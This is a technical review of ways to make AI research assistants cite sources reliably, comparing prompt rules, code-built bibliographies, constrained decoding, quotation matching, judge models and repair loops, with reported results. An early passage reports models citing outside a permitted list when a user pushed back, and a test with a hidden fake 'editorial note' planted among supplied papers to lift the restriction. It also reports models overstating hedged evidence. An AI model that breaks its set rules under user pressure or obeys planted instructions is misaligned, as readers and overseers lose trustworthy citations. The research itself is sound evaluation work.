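The restricted prompt worked very well here, but it changed several things at once. It removed the permission to cite from memory, banned fabrication and offered the placeholder as an acceptable answer. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most. It also didn't test whether the supplied papers supported the claims that cited them.

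No code enforced the restricted prompt, and the models sometimes broke its rules when a user argued with them. In a follow-up test, the user responded to the draft by claiming that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini then cited something outside the four papers for 26 of 36 uncovered subtopics (72%). GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24 (8%) and otherwise asked the user to supply suitable papers. When a false "editorial note" lifting the restriction was hidden among the supplied papers, both models ignored it.

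A lookup in code would have blocked all 28 of those citations, because none of them pointed to a supplied paper. But it wouldn't have stopped the models from citing one of the four supplied papers for a subtopic that paper doesn't cover. The follow-up test didn't count that as a failure, even though it is the easiest way for a model to give an insistent user a citation while staying within a closed list.

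Rules in the prompt were also less effective at controlling wording. Jha and colleagues asked the models to polish paragraphs that were already properly hedged. With an ordinary prompt, all 45 revisions overstated the evidence, usually by dropping a hedge. With rules against this, 28 of 45 still did. The paragraphs were artificial and the measure was a crude count of words and numbers, so the exact rate means little. But the problem matters for any closed list, because an edit can strengthen a claim without changing its identifier, which will still pass the lookup.

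### Bibliographies built by code

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* that a prompt telling the model not to fabricate is "advice the model may or may not follow". They and others therefore use code to build the reference list from database records, so the model never writes a title, an author's name or a DOI.

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that lets an assistant cite only records it has retrieved from DBLP, the computer science catalogue. If a draft mentions "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", the model searches DBLP through the tool, picks a result and gives the tool that record's key. The tool downloads the record, changes only the short label that the manuscript uses for the reference, and stores the record. When the model requests the finished bibliography,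 the tool writes all the records to a file and returns only the file's location.

The model still has to copy the key correctly, so it adds each record as soon as it finds it. This is safer than recalling a list of keys at the end of a long conversation.

Szeider tested the tool three times on 104 vague references with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one setup, the model had only web search. In another, it could search DBLP but wrote the entries itself.

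| Result | Web search, model writes entry | DBLP, model writes entry | DBLP, code writes entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The wrong details were often plausible. In one case the model turned the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad into "Manal Abu Hammad". Access to DBLP removed such errors even when the model still wrote the entries. Having code write the entries instead mainly fixed missing DOIs, volumes and page numbers.

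Nearly one in six references was still to the wrong paper. These errors are harder to spot when code builds the entries, because every detail is correct for the paper described. Some requests were too vague for anyone to resolve, but a user could have clarified them if the model had been able to ask.

The test also favors the tool because Szeider drew all 104 papers from DBLP, so each had a record to find. DBLP also supplied the reference answers, so a mistake copied from DBLP would have counted as correct.

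Ye and colleagues built PaperClaw, a system that writes whole research papers and takes its references from open scholarly indexes. A validator looks up each reference by its identifier in one index and by its title in another, then labels it "verified", "mismatch", "not found" or "unknown". The model that writes the paper receives only validated references. Ye and colleagues don't measure how accurate the resulting citations are.

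They do say that the same procedure produced their own reference list, but that list contains errors. One entry gives the researcher Ed H. Chi's full name, while several others list him only as "Ed H." The surname probably disappeared in an index or in the code that read it. A table caption in the same paper has a question mark where a citation should be, which usually means that the citation's label matches no entry in the bibliography. PaperClaw automatically checks for this fault, so either the check missed it or someone edited the caption afterwards.

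A bibliographic record also contains little or none of a paper's text, so an assistant can cite a real paper with entirely correct details without ever having opened it. To rule that out, a developer has to combine the code-built bibliography with an evidence log.

### Pointing to the passage

A reader who gets only the name of a 40-page document may have to search all of it for one figure. A passage-level citation gives the document's identifier and the relevant passage, its position in the text, or both. The table from step 4 of the photonics assistant records positions. Anthropic's Citations feature is a ready-made interface for this kind of citation, with pointers to supplied documents.

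Character positions are useful only if the system keeps the text it retrieved. If the council edits its web page, the passage that began at character 4,210 may begin somewhere else or be gone.

Having the model write out a passage is riskier than having it give the passage's position, because it may misquote. In the FullCite format, every claim is followed by a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation. To prevent misquotation, *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares asking for this format in the prompt, enforcing it while the model writes, and correcting the quotations afterwards.

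### Constrained decoding

Forcing the format relies on how a language model writes. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system picks one. In *constrained decoding*, code sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the pick. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, the new probability is

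$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The code keeps track of whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, because the allowed tokens differ for each. Suppose the assistant has retrieved three short documents:

- D1: "Injuries fell by 23% near the schools and rose by 4% on nearby streets."
- D2: "Parents at nine schools supported the closures."
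- D3: "The council will review the scheme in June."

The model has written the claim "Injuries fell by 23% across the town" and now has to give an identifier. It assigns a probability of 0.90 to D7, which doesn't exist, 0.05 to D1, 0.04 to D2 and 0.01 to D3. The code removes D7 and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.10, which gives 0.5 for D1, 0.4 for D2 and 0.1 for D3.

If the system picks D1, the quotation must follow D1's text. After "Injuries fell by", the only allowed word is "23%". A quotation that started at "by" could continue with either "23%" or "4%", since "by" occurs twice. The model finishes with "Injuries fell by 23% near the schools", which is an exact quotation from a retrieved document.

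D1 doesn't support the claim, because it reports a fall near the schools and a rise on nearby streets, while the claim is about the whole town. The system could almost as easily have picked D2, and the model would then have had to quote the parents' opinions as evidence about injuries. The output also doesn't show that the model put 90% of its probability on a document that hadn't been retrieved, which might have been a useful warning.

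### Matching quotations afterwards

The third method lets the model write freely and then corrects its quotations. Yeginbergen and colleagues noticed that many were only a word or two off. Their program therefore looks in the cited document for the most similar passage and substitutes it if the two are close enough. It measures closeness by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words that two passages share divided by the number that appear in either:

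$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

The minimum similarity is 0.7. If the model writes "Injuries fell by 23% near schools", its sentence shares six words with the passage in D1, and the two contain seven different words between them. The similarity is 6/7, or 0.86, so the program restores the missing "the".

But suppose the model writes "Injuries rose by 23% near the schools". The two sentences share six of their eight distinct words, which gives 0.75. The program would accept this too and replace it with the real quotation, which contradicts the model's claim.

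### The three methods compared

Yeginbergen and colleagues tested the methods with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, on three sets of questions: ambiguous factual questions (ASQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ), and questions from specialists in 32 fields (ExpertQA). The models received the documents, so they didn't have to search for them. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for citing the right documents and quoting the right passages.

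| Questions and model | Documents: prompt | Documents: constrained | Documents: matched later | Passages: prompt | Passages: constrained | Passages: matched later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen | 33.9 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA, Gemma | 18.2 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ, Qwen | 58.1 | 43.4 | 49.3 | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ, Gemma | 36.6 | 38.9 | 43.4 | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
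| ExpertQA, Qwen | 56.4 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma | 42.2 | 56.1 | 44.2 | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Both enforced methods found the right passages more often than prompting did, except for Gemma on BioASQ. Later matching did at least as well as constrained decoding at finding the right passages in every row, although some of the gaps are tiny. This is possibly because one badly chosen word commits a constrained model to the wrong passage, whereas the matching program compares the whole quotation.

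The passage scores for constrained decoding, between 17 and 55, show that quoting a source exactly does not ensure quoting the right passage. The method only allows words that are in the source, so the low scores come largely from quoting the wrong part or quoting too much or too little. The scores may be slightly too low, because GPT-5.4 mini picked the expected passages for ASQA and ExpertQA, and other passages might have served as well. But scores were even lower on BioASQ, where human annotators chose the passages.

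A simpler program beat all of these methods on ASQA, scoring 93.7 for documents and 75.1 for passages. It had Gemma write an answer without citations, then searched the documents for the best-matching sentences. Adding citations afterwards did badly in the 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, but they measured whether the passages supported the statements. Here the score depended on finding the expected sources, and an ASQA question came with only 1.6 documents on average, so there were few wrong documents the program could cite.

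These small models struggled with five documents, and a research assistant may retrieve dozens of pages. On BioASQ, where every question came with five documents, 81.8% of citations went to the first two. A developer could shuffle the documents to spread the citations more evenly, but this wouldn't improve how well the model reads them. Larger models may do better on all of these measures.

### What each design guarantees

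| Design | The source exists | The system retrieved its text | The quotation is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Bibliography built by code | As far as the catalogue is right | No | No |
| Closed list, checked by code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closed list with positions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if code copies out the passage |
| Constrained decoding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later matching | Yes, if code checks the identifier | Yes, if code checks the identifier | Yes, after the correction |

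These guarantees hold only if the code has no bugs and the evidence log is accurate. A source can also count as "retrieved" when the log contains only a search engine's snippet of it.

None of the designs guarantees that a cited source supports the claim, because the code compares only identifiers and strings of characters. Whether "23% near the schools" supports a claim about the whole town depends on what the words mean. Requiring a closer match between claim and source wouldn't solve this, since a report has to paraphrase and combine its sources. A rule that allowed only exact copies would turn the report into a list of quotations, and even an exact copy can mislead if the next sentence in the source qualifies it.

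### What the restrictions cost

A closed list leaves out every source the system can't reach. When the photonics assistant finds a paper behind a paywall, it stores only the abstract and adds the paper to a list of missing documents, which a person can upload later. Until then, the assistant has no passage to cite for a measurement that appears only in the full text. Catalogues are also limited by subject. DBLP covers computer science, so it would be of little use for a report on school streets.

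Strict formats also lead to missing answers. When a FullCite answer broke the format, the model could try again up to three times. If it still failed, the system printed a statement that it couldn't answer from the documents. This statement replaced the answer for about 40% of the ASQA questions. The F1 scores may not fully reflect these failures. If Qwen had failed on 40% of the questions and each failure had counted as zero, its average could have been at most 60, but it was 74.6. Either the scores leave out the failures or Gemma had far more of them than Qwen.

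Forcing citations also changed the answers. With prompting alone, models often answered yes/no questions without giving a source. Under constrained decoding, the score for correct yes/no answers fell from 81.8 to 63.9 on BioASQ and from 60.7 to 38.5 on ExpertQA. Yeginbergen and colleagues treat prompting's higher scores as a side effect of the missing citations. That is fair if an answer without a source is worthless, but someone who mainly needs the right answer would lose a lot. Short factual answers on BioASQ, however, were closer to the expected answers under constrained decoding (52.3, against 42.2 with prompting).

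The reports may also be less pleasant to read. In a blind comparison on six photonics questions, experts gave the closed-list assistant 4.3 for clarity and a plain GPT model 5.0. For use of evidence, the assistant scored 4.2 and the plain model 1.3. Six questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts were colleagues of the people who built the assistant.

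## How reliable are automatic judgments that a source supports a claim?

In recent tests, judge models given a claim and the right passage agreed with people on about nine verdicts in ten. They did worse when they had to find the passage first or when the claim combined several facts. If unsupported claims are rare, a judge that is right nine times in ten can still flag more supported claims than unsupported ones.

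### From a sentence to a verdict

To check whether a source supports a report's claims, a program usually splits the report into individual claims, restores the context each one has lost, finds the relevant passages in the cited source, and uses a model to judge whether those passages support the claim.

Automatic judgments of support test whether the source *entails* the claim. A text entails a claim if someone who reads and accepts the text would conclude that the claim is true. "Injuries fell from 13 to 10" entails "injuries fell by 23%". It doesn't entail "the street closures reduced injuries", because something else may have caused the fall. An *entailment model* is a small model trained on pairs of texts labeled for whether the first entails the second. A general language model can also judge entailment from written instructions.

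*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a complete checker for scholarly citations. One model turns the citing sentence into a standalone claim. The system cuts the source into overlapping pieces of 512 characters, then picks the 15 pieces closest in meaning to the claim and the 15 that best match its wording. A ranking model keeps the top three, and a final model reads them and gives a verdict with reasons.

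Every step can introduce errors. Splitting, for example, can drop a qualifier. Suppose the report on school streets contains the sentence "In the two towns that also lowered the speed limit, injuries fell by 23%." A careless split produces the claim "Injuries fell by 23%", which is broader than anything in the report, and the judge may reject it even though the original sentence was correct.

Haan's clean-up step has a similar weakness. It turns "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" into "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%", which changes a report of one study's result into a general claim. If a review article describes Smith's result and then a larger trial that failed to repeat it, the article supports the original sentence but not the shortened one.

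Some claims can't be verified without their context. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 public test sets, including "This is not considered overpopulation." They used a language model to filter out statements that couldn't be verified on their own, which removed about 42% of the examples. A checker for real reports can't discard such claims, so it has to look for their context earlier in the text.

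The search for passages can miss the most important one. Haan's judge receives at most 1,536 characters, or about 250 words, of a source that may run to 40 pages. Suppose the 23% figure is on page 3 of the council's evaluation, and page 31 includes the remark that "changes of this size are common from one year to the next". That remark shares almost no words with the claim that the closures cut injuries by 23%, so the search would probably leave it out, and the judge would pass the claim.

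A claim may also need two sources to support it, as the earlier comparison of injuries in two neighbouring towns did. Haan's system judges each source separately, so it may label such a claim "partially supported" even if the two sources together support it fully. Haan acknowledges this limitation.

Finally, the judge can overlook a changed number or date, such as 32% instead of 23%, in a sentence that otherwise matches its source. Ordinary code could compare the digits, but it would also reject a 23% that a reader can calculate by adding 13 and 10, or "1,000" where the source gives 1,000.3. Seo and colleagues class the last case as ambiguous because the precision needed depends on the context.

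### Which labels a verdict needs

Checkers differ in the verdicts they allow. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human and model judges on cited answers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests fact-checkers on deep research reports. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for a checker it uses when comparing such reports.

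| Source | Labels |
|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Attributable, not attributable |
| *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* | Full support, partial support, no support |
| Huang and colleagues | Supported, inconclusive, contradictory |
| Haan | Supported, partially supported, unsupported, uncertain |
| Wu and colleagues | Supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material, not cited |

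A lenient judge that can only label claims supported or unsupported might accept "injuries fell by 23% and traffic did not move to nearby streets" because the source reports the 23% fall, even if the source doesn't support the statement about traffic. Wu and colleagues therefore tell their judge to label a claim partially supported when the source supports only one component of it.

A middle label is also the hardest to apply consistently. In the TREC comparison, the human judges and GPT-4o disagreed mainly over partial support. Haan gives different labels to three claims that all turn a hedged finding into a certainty. "Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular disease risk" is "partially supported" by a source that reports reductions of up to 50% in some studies. "Drinking coffee cures cancer" is "unsupported" by a source that calls the evidence inconclusive. "Vitamin D supplementation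 prevents all cases of osteoporosis" is "uncertain", although the source describes varying effectiveness.

The judge also needs a label for material it couldn't read. Otherwise, a sound citation could fail because a publisher's site blocked the checker. The instructions in *CompareDR* forbid treating a failure to retrieve a source as a contradiction of the claim ("Failed acquisition is not contradiction").

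Prompt instructions don't always work. When Wu and colleagues audited their checker, they found cases where it had treated an inaccessible source as a reason for a lower score. Code could prevent this more reliably, because the program that fetches the page can detect a failed download and label the source inaccessible without asking the model.

Their scale still has no label for a page that the judge read in full and that never mentions the claim. Such a page neither partially supports the claim nor contradicts it, so it is presumably labeled "insufficient material", along with pages that never loaded. Anyone enforcing a citation requirement would want to separate the two, because a citation to a page that never mentions the claim has failed, while a citation to a page that didn't load still needs checking.

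Wu and colleagues also ask the judge for separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The judge may use other sources for the second verdict but not the first. In one case, a report by Gemini's agent gave operating temperatures for a spinning cone column, a machine that removes alcohol from wine, but cited a study of a different technology called GoLo. The citation would be wrong even if another source confirmed the temperatures.

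### How well people agree

Researchers usually measure an automatic judge against human labels, so the result depends on how reliable those labels are. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims backed by quotations, two people labeled 70 claim-quotation pairs as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They chose the same label for 64 (91.4%).

Two people who labelled at random would also agree sometimes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

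$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Chance alone would produce 41.6% agreement, given how often each annotator used each label. Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416), or about 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Judging support from a short quotation is fairly easy. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. In *CiteGuard* (2025), Choi, Guo and colleagues asked experts whether a suggested paper would serve as well as the one originally cited, and agreement was 72.7%. When Seo and colleagues had pairs of annotators review 344 examples where a model had disputed the existing label with plausible reasons, the annotators initially agreed on only 52.4%.

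Two people can also agree and both be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested for this by hiding claims with known answers among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking in reports. The reports answered research questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields. Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 contained an error the researchers had planted, such as an overgeneralisation or a misattributed citation, and 23 were sound.

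The specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). Only 23 of the claims were sound, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. Even if the specialists' 56 mistakes included wrongly rejecting all 23 sound claims, they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

The specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI agent's verdict and reasons. In the first such round, the agent alone was right about 73% of the hidden claims, and the specialists who reviewed its work reached 80%. Of 23 claims that they had judged correctly and the agent had not, they changed their minds on only four. After two more rounds with stronger agents, they reached 90.9%. The same claims came up in every round, though, so some of the later gain may come from having more time to think.

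Some of the mistakes that studies attribute to models are human errors. In the TREC comparison, a second person reviewed cases where GPT-4o and the first human judge had disagreed, and agreed with GPT-4o more often. The first judges made some of their errors because they hadn't read the passage carefully.

### Judges that receive the text

The best results come from tests where the judge doesn't have to search for evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched one annotator on 91.4% of 70 claim-source pairs and the other on 88.6%, about as well as the annotators matched each other. Whenever the model and an annotator disagreed, the model was stricter. Both annotators accepted all 30 pairs that the model rated fully supported, but the sample is so small that the actual false-pass rate could be as high as about 10%.

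*Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports similar agreement for a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, which sorted citation problems along five dimensions. On 200 samples per dimension, its kappa against the majority of three annotators was between 0.79 and 0.88.

Other judges are too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and their citations. The model judge's verdicts on full support matched theirs for 69% of the claims, and its verdicts on single citations matched in 75% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements over full support, or about 21 of the 80 claims, the model accepted a claim that the researcher did not. When the study left out one system whose claims were hard to interpret, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations.

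A judge's strictness depends on the model as well as the task. In the multimodal audit, three judges assessed the same claims. They matched one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and the other on 80.4% to 90.2%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and agreed least with each annotator.

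GPT-4o was extremely strict in *CiteGuard*. Choi and colleagues tested it on sentences from computer science papers and the references that belonged to them. It never accepted a wrong reference, but it accepted only 16–17% of the right ones when it saw abstracts, and 36–38% when it saw full texts. Choi and colleagues put this down to limited knowledge of the field, including trouble with small differences in terminology. A paper's abstract may also simply lack the detail for which another paper cites it. (*CiteGuard* is better known for an accuracy of 68.1%, close to the human 69.2%, but that figure measures how often the system found the missing reference for a sentence. It isn't a rate of correct support verdicts.)

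In the broadest comparison, Seo and colleagues ran 13 models on 1,749 examples, half supported and half not, and scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. OpenAI's o1 did best, scoring 88.7 when its prompt included nine worked examples. Without them it scored 85.4. MiniCheck, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, scored 81.2.

o1 and MiniCheck often misjudged claims that combined several facts. On CoverBench, a set of complex claims that often involve tables or structured data, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3, compared with about 50 for guessing.

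The researchers improved a similar small model by training it on artificial chains of facts. They took a fact from one Wikipedia page, asked a question about it, answered the question from another page, and wrote a statement that needed both pages to support it. To make unsupported examples, they removed some of the pages or altered a detail. The model's CoverBench score rose from 58.5 to 66.0.

Errors in the test sets can distort comparisons between checkers. Annotators found that 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%) had a wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. After the wrong labels were corrected and the ambiguous examples removed, o1's score without worked examples rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth among the nine models ranked. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because the annotators reviewed only examples where at least one of four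 models disagreed with the label, so a wrong label that all four agreed with stayed in the test set.

Haan's test provides less evidence about accuracy because its expected labels came from GPT-4.1. A 4-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen3, trained for the task, matched those labels on 66.4% of about 112 examples, so the score measures how well a small model imitates a larger one. GPT-4.1 also worked from retrieved snippets, so the test can't measure how often the search misses the decisive passage.

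Earlier studies found automatic judgments less reliable. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found GPT-4 about 85% accurate on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. *AttributionBench* (2024) concluded that the task was still very difficult, even for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Developers have long since replaced the models tested in these studies.

### Judges that search for evidence

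*DeepFact* sets a harder task, because the checker has to find evidence in the wider literature. It tests whether a claim is true, as far as published research can show, so a claim can pass even if its own citation is bad.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision for "supported" | Sound claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
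| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time (GPT-4.1) | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | Not given |

SAFE relies on short search snippets and often rejects a claim because it finds no evidence. GPT Researcher, a general research agent used as a checker, accepts almost any claim whose topic matches what it finds. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own agent, summarises the documents it finds and then examines each one using detailed questions about the claim. At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232.

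DeepFact-Eval has an advantage on this test. In the later review rounds, the specialists revised the test labels in response to DeepFact-Eval's arguments, so some labels probably reflect how it interprets evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such updates can tune a benchmark to the participating agents, and they plan to have experts recheck the labels as changes accumulate.

### What the error rates do to a report

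As with the search for invented references, the effect of a judge's errors depends on how many faults there are to find. Suppose a report has 200 claims, of which 40 are unsupported. The judge catches 85% of the unsupported claims and accepts 90% of the sound ones. It catches 34 faults and misses 6. It also rejects 16 of the 160 sound claims. If a better assistant writes a report with only 10 unsupported claims, the same judge gives these results on average:

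| | 40 of 200 unsupported | 10 of 200 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 34 | 8.5 |
| Sound claims flagged | 16 | 19 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 32% | 69% |
| Unsupported claims passed | 6 | 1.5 |
| Sound claims passed | 144 | 171 |
| Share of passed claims that are unsupported | 4% | 0.9% |

The judge hasn't changed, but most of its flags are now wrong. For a judge that catches a share $c$ of unsupported claims and accepts a share $a$ of sound ones, in a report where a share $u$ of the claims is unsupported, the share of false alarms among the flags is

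$$\frac{(1-a)(1-u)}{(1-a)(1-u) + cu}.$$

For this judge, that share exceeds one half when fewer than about 21 of the 200 claims are unsupported. Published failure rates range from a few percent of a report's citations to most of them, so a developer could see a share above or below one half.

The imaginary judge performs close to the best real one. Accuracy, precision and acceptance rate imply that DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 catches about 80% of unsupported claims. SAFE catches about as many, while GPT Researcher catches only about 22%. The next table applies these rates to the report with 40 unsupported claims.

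| Checker | Flags | False alarms among them | Claims passed | Unsupported among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 45 | 13 | 155 | 8 (5%) |
| GPT Researcher | 11 | 2 | 189 | 31 (16%) |
| SAFE | 127 | 95 | 73 | 8 (11%) |

GPT Researcher rarely flags a claim, and checking a report with it only lowers the share of unsupported claims from 20% to 16%. SAFE would block more than half of the supported claims.

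The same arithmetic explains why a test score may not carry over to real use. Half of the examples in the study by Seo and colleagues were unsupported, but the share may be far lower in a good report. Before relying on a judge, a developer needs to measure both of its error rates on reports from the system it will check, and estimate how often that system makes unsupported claims.

### Should a model judge its own report?

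A developer can save effort by having the model that wrote the report check it too. The main risk is that the model repeats its own mistakes. If it misread "23 injuries" as "a 23% fall" while writing, it may do so again while checking. It may also accept a claim because the fact was in its training data, even though the cited page doesn't mention it.

The paper that reported the 85% figure for GPT-4 cautioned against over-optimism in 2023 because New Bing ran on GPT-4, so the same model had in effect written the answers and judged them. The figure doesn't show how much this biased the result. Measuring the bias would require having two models judge both their own and each other's reports, then comparing their verdicts with careful human labels.

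Another model won't necessarily make different errors, either. In the TREC comparison, Llama 3.1 agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. A second person did too, so GPT-4o was probably right in many of its disagreements with that judge, but the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

*DeepFact* offers some evidence that a second opinion helps. Huang and colleagues had three agents judge claims alone, then had each review another's verdict alongside its own. In every pairing, the verdicts after review were more accurate than the original verdicts of the agent under review. It made little difference whether the reviewer was the stronger or the weaker agent. All three ran on OpenAI models, and two were the same program with different models, so the gain didn't depend on using a rival company's model. It probably came from the extra evidence the second agent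 found.

A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to the evidence, such as the order in which it reads texts. Wu and colleagues had models compare pairs of reports, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-5.5 reversed its preference in 6.3% of comparisons, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.3%. The models compared whole reports on points such as reasoning and readability, so these rates don't apply directly to support checks. But order could also affect a judge that reads several passages for one claim, and a developer can test for this by shuffling the passages.

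The same experiment provides weak evidence against strong favouritism. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked four research agents, including OpenAI's, in the same order. If GPT-5.5 had strongly favoured OpenAI's agent, the two rankings would probably have differed.

If only one model is available, the developer can at least run the check in a fresh session that contains the claim, its context and the source text but none of the writer's notes or reasoning. This removes the writer's justifications, but the two sessions still share the same model's habits. A different model is safer for the final verdict, particularly if the system rewrites failed claims until the judge accepts them. Either way, someone should regularly read a sample of the claims that passed, because the system won't flag those it passed by mistake.

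## What should the system do when a citation fails a check?

When a citation fails a check, the system should find a source that supports the claim, narrow the claim to fit its source, delete the claim, or keep it with a visible note that it is unverified. The right choice depends on which check failed and why. The system also needs a limit on how many times it tries to fix a claim, because a model that keeps rewriting an unsupported claim will probably produce a version that the judge wrongly accepts.

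### The retry loop

The loop below handles each claim separately, so that a fault in one sentence doesn't lead the model to rewrite the others.

1. A program splits the draft into claims and records which source each one cites.
2. Ordinary code runs the cheap checks. It finds claims without a citation, looks up every cited source in the evidence log, and tests whether addresses and references are real.
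3. A judge model compares each claim that passed step 2 with the text of its source.
4. If a page didn't load, code tries the download again and looks for an archived copy. If neither works, code marks the claim as unverified.
5. For any other fault, code sends the writing model the claim, the sentences around it, the source's text and a description of the fault. The model may search for more sources. It then returns a new citation, a narrower claim or a decision to delete.
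6. Code replaces the old sentence with the new one and leaves the rest of the report as it was.
7. The new sentence goes back through steps 2 and 3, along with any sentence whose meaning depends on it.
8. If a claim still fails after two repairs, code deletes it.
9. When no repairs are left to do, a different judge model reads every claim that the first judge accepted, including those that passed at the first attempt. Code deletes the claims it rejects, and the writing model gets no further attempt.

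Running the cheap checks first saves money, because looking up an identifier costs almost nothing, while a judge that searches for its own evidence can cost more than a dollar per claim. It also keeps the judge from having to assess pages that don't exist.

Step 4 doesn't involve the writing model because rewording a claim can't open a blocked page. If the model receives only a notice that the citation failed, it may replace a sound source with a worse one that loads.

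The fault description in step 5 should explain what the source contains, so that the model can see what to change. An example is "The evaluation reports a 23% fall near the schools, but the sentence applies it to the whole town." If the description is only "Citation rejected", the model may simply attach another page without checking that it supports the sentence. Searching the evidence log before the web also makes sense, because the agent may have already retrieved the right document but cited the wrong one.

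The "unverified" mark in step 4 is only for sources that the system couldn't read. If the judge has read the page and found no support, marking the claim "unverified" would make it look better supported than it is.

### An example with ten claims

Suppose the councillor's report on school streets makes ten claims. Six pass every check at the first attempt, and four fail.

| Claim in the draft | Fault | Repair | Result |
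|---|---|---|---|
| Parents at nine schools supported the closures | The address returns a 404 error, has no archived copy and isn't in the evidence log | The model searches again and finds the council's consultation report | Same claim with a new source, which passes |
| Injuries fell by 23% across the town | The evaluation reports the fall only near the schools | The model changes "across the town" to "near the schools" | Narrower claim, which passes |
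| The closures made pupils more punctual | The cited page doesn't mention punctuality | Two more searches find no source | Code deletes the claim |
| A neighbouring town ended its scheme in 2024 | The newspaper's site blocks the download, and there is no archived copy | A second download also fails | The claim stays, marked as unverified |

The report now has nine claims, eight of them verified. Part of the improvement comes from deleting the claim about punctuality. If the system had kept it, the result would have been eight out of ten. The councillor also can't tell that a claim was deleted unless the system keeps a list of deletions.

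The deletion could also damage one of the six sound claims. Suppose the sentence after the one on punctuality began "They also need volunteers at every barrier", where "they" meant the closures. Without the punctuality sentence, "they" follows the sentence about parents and seems to refer to the parents. The model has to replace "They" with "The closures", and the edited sentence needs a new check even though the original passed.

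Dependent sentences are harder to find when they are far apart. If a summary on the first page had repeated the 23% figure for the whole town, repairing only the sentence on page four would have left the error where most people would read it. Code can catch many such cases by searching the report for the same number or for other sentences that cite the same source.

### Hard and soft constraints

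If a fault remains after the last attempt to fix it, a *hard constraint* stops the system, while a *soft constraint* records the fault and lets the system continue. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) added both to DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models.

In DSPy, the developer wrote a condition in ordinary code and an error message to go with it. If the model's output failed the condition, DSPy reran the step with the failed output and the message added to the prompt. In one example from DSPy's documentation, a search query had to be shorter than 100 characters. The model's first query was too long, and on the retry it shortened "Royal Shakespeare Company" to "RSC" and dropped other words. DSPy allowed two retries by default. If the output still failed, a condition declared with `Assert` halted the program, while one declared with `Suggest` logged the failure and let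 the program continue.

The paper tested assertions in four case studies, including one in which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote long answers with citations. Overall, the models complied with the constraints more often when assertions were used. The result is little evidence of how much current models need such help, but most retry loops are still based on this mechanism.

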